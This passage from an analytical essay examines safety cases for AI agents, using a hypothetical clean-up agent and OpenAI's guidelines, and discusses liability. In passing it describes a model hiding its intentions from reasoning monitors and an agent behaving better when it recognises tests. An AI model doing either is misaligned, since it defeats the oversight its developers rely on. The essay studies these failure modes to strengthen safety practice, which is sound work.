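A cautious reader would allow for sampling error in these results. Three wrong removals in 30,000 runs are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate as high as 2.6 in 10,000, and five missed mistakes out of 100 are compatible with managers missing about 10 per cent. Together, these upper limits give one permanent loss in about 38,000 runs, which does not meet the claimed rate. Using both upper limits at once is pessimistic, but the developer would have to justify the lower estimate or run more tests. If customers start 50,000 runs a day, the expected loss is one folder every four days under the lower estimate and more than one a day under the higher.

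The fourth sub-claim keeps the argument current after release. At those volumes, the developer would expect about 35 wrong removals a week, so 70 restored folders in one week would be extremely unlikely unless something had changed. US government guidance on incidents during AI training and testing follows a similar principle. The guidance's ten voluntary practices include confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

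### Where unforeseen steps weaken the case

The developer designed this case around lost data because that was the harm it had thought of. Suppose that the agent moves a folder that the payroll program needs, and twelve employees miss their wages on Friday. The manager restores the folder on Monday. The top claim is still true, since nothing was permanently lost, but the agent has done harm that the case does not cover. thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely in places on listing the risks that remain.

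Well-designed permissions can partly make up for an incomplete list. An agent told to free disk space might cancel the nightly backups, and nobody would notice until the disk failed. A rule against deleting files would not prevent this, but allowing the agent only to move files would, even if nobody had thought about backups. The drawback is that the agent can't clear a cache or compress a log unless the developer adds those abilities and checks what else they allow.

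The phrase "small offices" is also vague. In one office, the manager goes away for the whole of August, and the 30 days run out before anyone opens the list. In another, two firms share a server, and the manager of one doesn't recognise the other's folders. The developer could fix the first problem by counting the 30 days from when somebody opens the list, but it has to learn about the problem first. A developer that knows less about where its agent will work will discover more of these details from customers.

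The 30,000 test runs may not represent real use either. The servers may have come from volunteers with unusually tidy folders, and an agent that recognised the copies as tests might have behaved better than it would for a customer.

A more serious weakness is that multiplying one in 10,000 by 5 per cent assumes that a folder the agent wrongly removes is no harder to recognise than any other. Each safeguard worked as well as the developer reported, but the two tend to fail on the same folders. The agent picks folders with dull names that nobody has opened for months, and those are the ones a busy manager is least likely to recognise as needed. The planted mistakes in the trial may have been current client files, which any manager would recognise. If managers overlook 80 per cent of the agent's actual mistakes, the agent permanently destroys needed data once in 12,500 runs, eight times as often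 as the top claim allows.

OpenAI's layers of protection could fail together too. The company argues that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm, but this is true only when the layers fail for different reasons. Its monitors and its judgement of a model's alignment both draw on what the model writes in its reasoning, so a model that learned to leave out its intentions could weaken both. OpenAI measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, and it doesn't want graders to see the model's reasoning because that might teach the model to disguise it. A safety case that relies on both layers should cover what happens if these precautions fail.

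### How frontier safety cases depart from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing before release is only one part of the argument for their safety.

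Feakins and colleagues also criticize how some researchers build their arguments. In one published example, test results directly support a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, with no argument for why those results are enough. Other researchers want to turn safety cases into fixed standards, or to write a separate case for each phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object that fixed standards lose the flexibility that made safety cases useful, and that separate cases hide how a decision in one phase affects another.

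The criticism undermines a common justification for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have worked in other industries. If AI developers don't use the methods of those industries, the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is no evidence that AI safety cases will work.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this. They begin during training, require developers to look for faults in the tasks that shape the model, and make the safety case depend on later incidents. The reviews described in November extend the process to release. But the three reviews do not yet form one continuous argument, and an engineer following established practice would want to see how a choice made in training, such as rewarding persistence, leads to particular limits on what the model can access when an employee uses it.

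#### Where the system ends

Another objection is that a safety case has to describe the system and the setting in which it will operate, and a capable agent makes both hard to define. The maker of an aircraft engine can specify the engine's parts and the temperatures and altitudes it must survive. But an agent that can install programs, use other people's services or hand work to other agents can add parts to itself while it runs. In OpenAI's July test, a safety case for one isolated agent would no longer have described the system once the agents could exchange messages.

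The developer can define the setting narrowly, for example as "servers of this type with no connection to the internet", but customers pay for general agents because they want to use them in many situations. A broad definition, such as "office work", covers the situations customers want but is too wide for any set of tests to represent.

A developer can sometimes enforce a setting instead of only describing it. The clean-up agent could refuse to start unless it found a working backup and a separate disk for removed files. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access similarly makes an assumption in the safety case true. Enforcement is much easier in a company's own training systems than on customers' computers, where owners can change almost anything. For a general agent on a customer's machine, the objection about undefined settings seems largely correct, so the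 developer should make weaker claims.

#### Whether an argument is better than a list of tests

Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" for safety cases that only document what a company had already decided to do. They relate this problem to an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone who must argue that a model is safe may start looking only for evidence that supports it.

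A list of test results would not remove that danger, because somebody still has to decide whether the results are good enough. For the clean-up agent, the list would include "3 wrong removals in 30,000 runs" and "95 of 100 planted mistakes caught", which both look reassuring. Unless the developer writes down how it combined these results, a colleague can't see and challenge its assumption that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The developer can also revise a written argument when a customer reports a lost folder, whereas the old test results would still be true.

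OpenAI's dissenting reports should make its safety cases less one-sided, provided that the dissenters are free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Both the dissenters and the leaders who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants to continue the run. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, resigned and argued that specific rules and new laws were not enough without a change of culture. His complaint is not direct evidence about the new safety cases, but his job was to write similar documents.

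thezvi doubts that the guidelines, even if OpenAI followed all of them, would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but still thinks them well worth adopting. For present-day agents, an explicit argument with known gaps is better than a set of good scores, as long as the developer treats the gaps as reasons to restrict the agent.

### What a safety case reveals about its author

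A safety case for the clean-up agent would help both sides in a lawsuit. Suppose the dissenting report had warned before the release that managers would overlook exactly the folders the agent mistook for junk, and had proposed keeping removed files for two years, long enough for most tax questions to arise. The developer kept the limit at 30 days, replying that managers had caught 95 per cent of the planted mistakes, and a client's receipts then disappeared.

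The client's lawyer could use these papers to show that the developer had foreseen the kind of harm, had measured the rate of wrong removals, and knew of a precaution. If a lost folder costs $2,000 on average and the agent destroys one in every 12,500 runs, the expected loss is 16 cents a run. If two years of storage cost 5 cents more per run and prevented three-quarters of the losses, it would save 12 cents a run, so the longer period would be justified under Judge Hand's formula. The developer could answer that it did not know the rate was one in 12,500 at the time. But a colleague had given a written reason to suspect that the developer's own figure was too low, and the developer could have repeated the trial with old folders.

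If the developer had accepted the proposal and the agent had still caused the payroll failure, the developer could have used the same papers to show that it had looked for dangers, taken the criticism seriously and spent money on a precaution. This would not have proved that the payroll failure was unforeseeable, because leaving a hazard off a list doesn't make it unforeseeable.

Some developers may try to protect themselves by adding a line such as "the agent may cause harm in ways we have not identified". A court should give such a line little weight in either side's favor, because it is too vague to suggest a precaution.

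A safety case also records who accepted a risk. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* argues that such documents make judgements reviewable by assigning evidence to particular people and presenting the remaining risk to those with authority to accept it. This would make it harder for a company to excuse itself by saying that knowledge of the risk was scattered among its staff. If three leaders approve a run after reading a dissenting report, none can plausibly say later that only the on-call engineers knew of the danger.

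Safety cases, like monitoring, can create evidence against a developer, which gives developers a reason to write them vaguely, discourage blunt dissent or skip them. Skipping them will become harder to defend as more developers prepare them. OpenAI has publicly argued that safety documentation should be required during frontier training, so it could hardly claim that preparing it is too burdensome. Its leaders have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not say how this would be enforced.

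A company that ignores its own published safety case may also face a claim for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI. But most safety cases will probably stay private, so the accounting firm's clients would need court-ordered disclosure to learn that someone had warned about folders like theirs.
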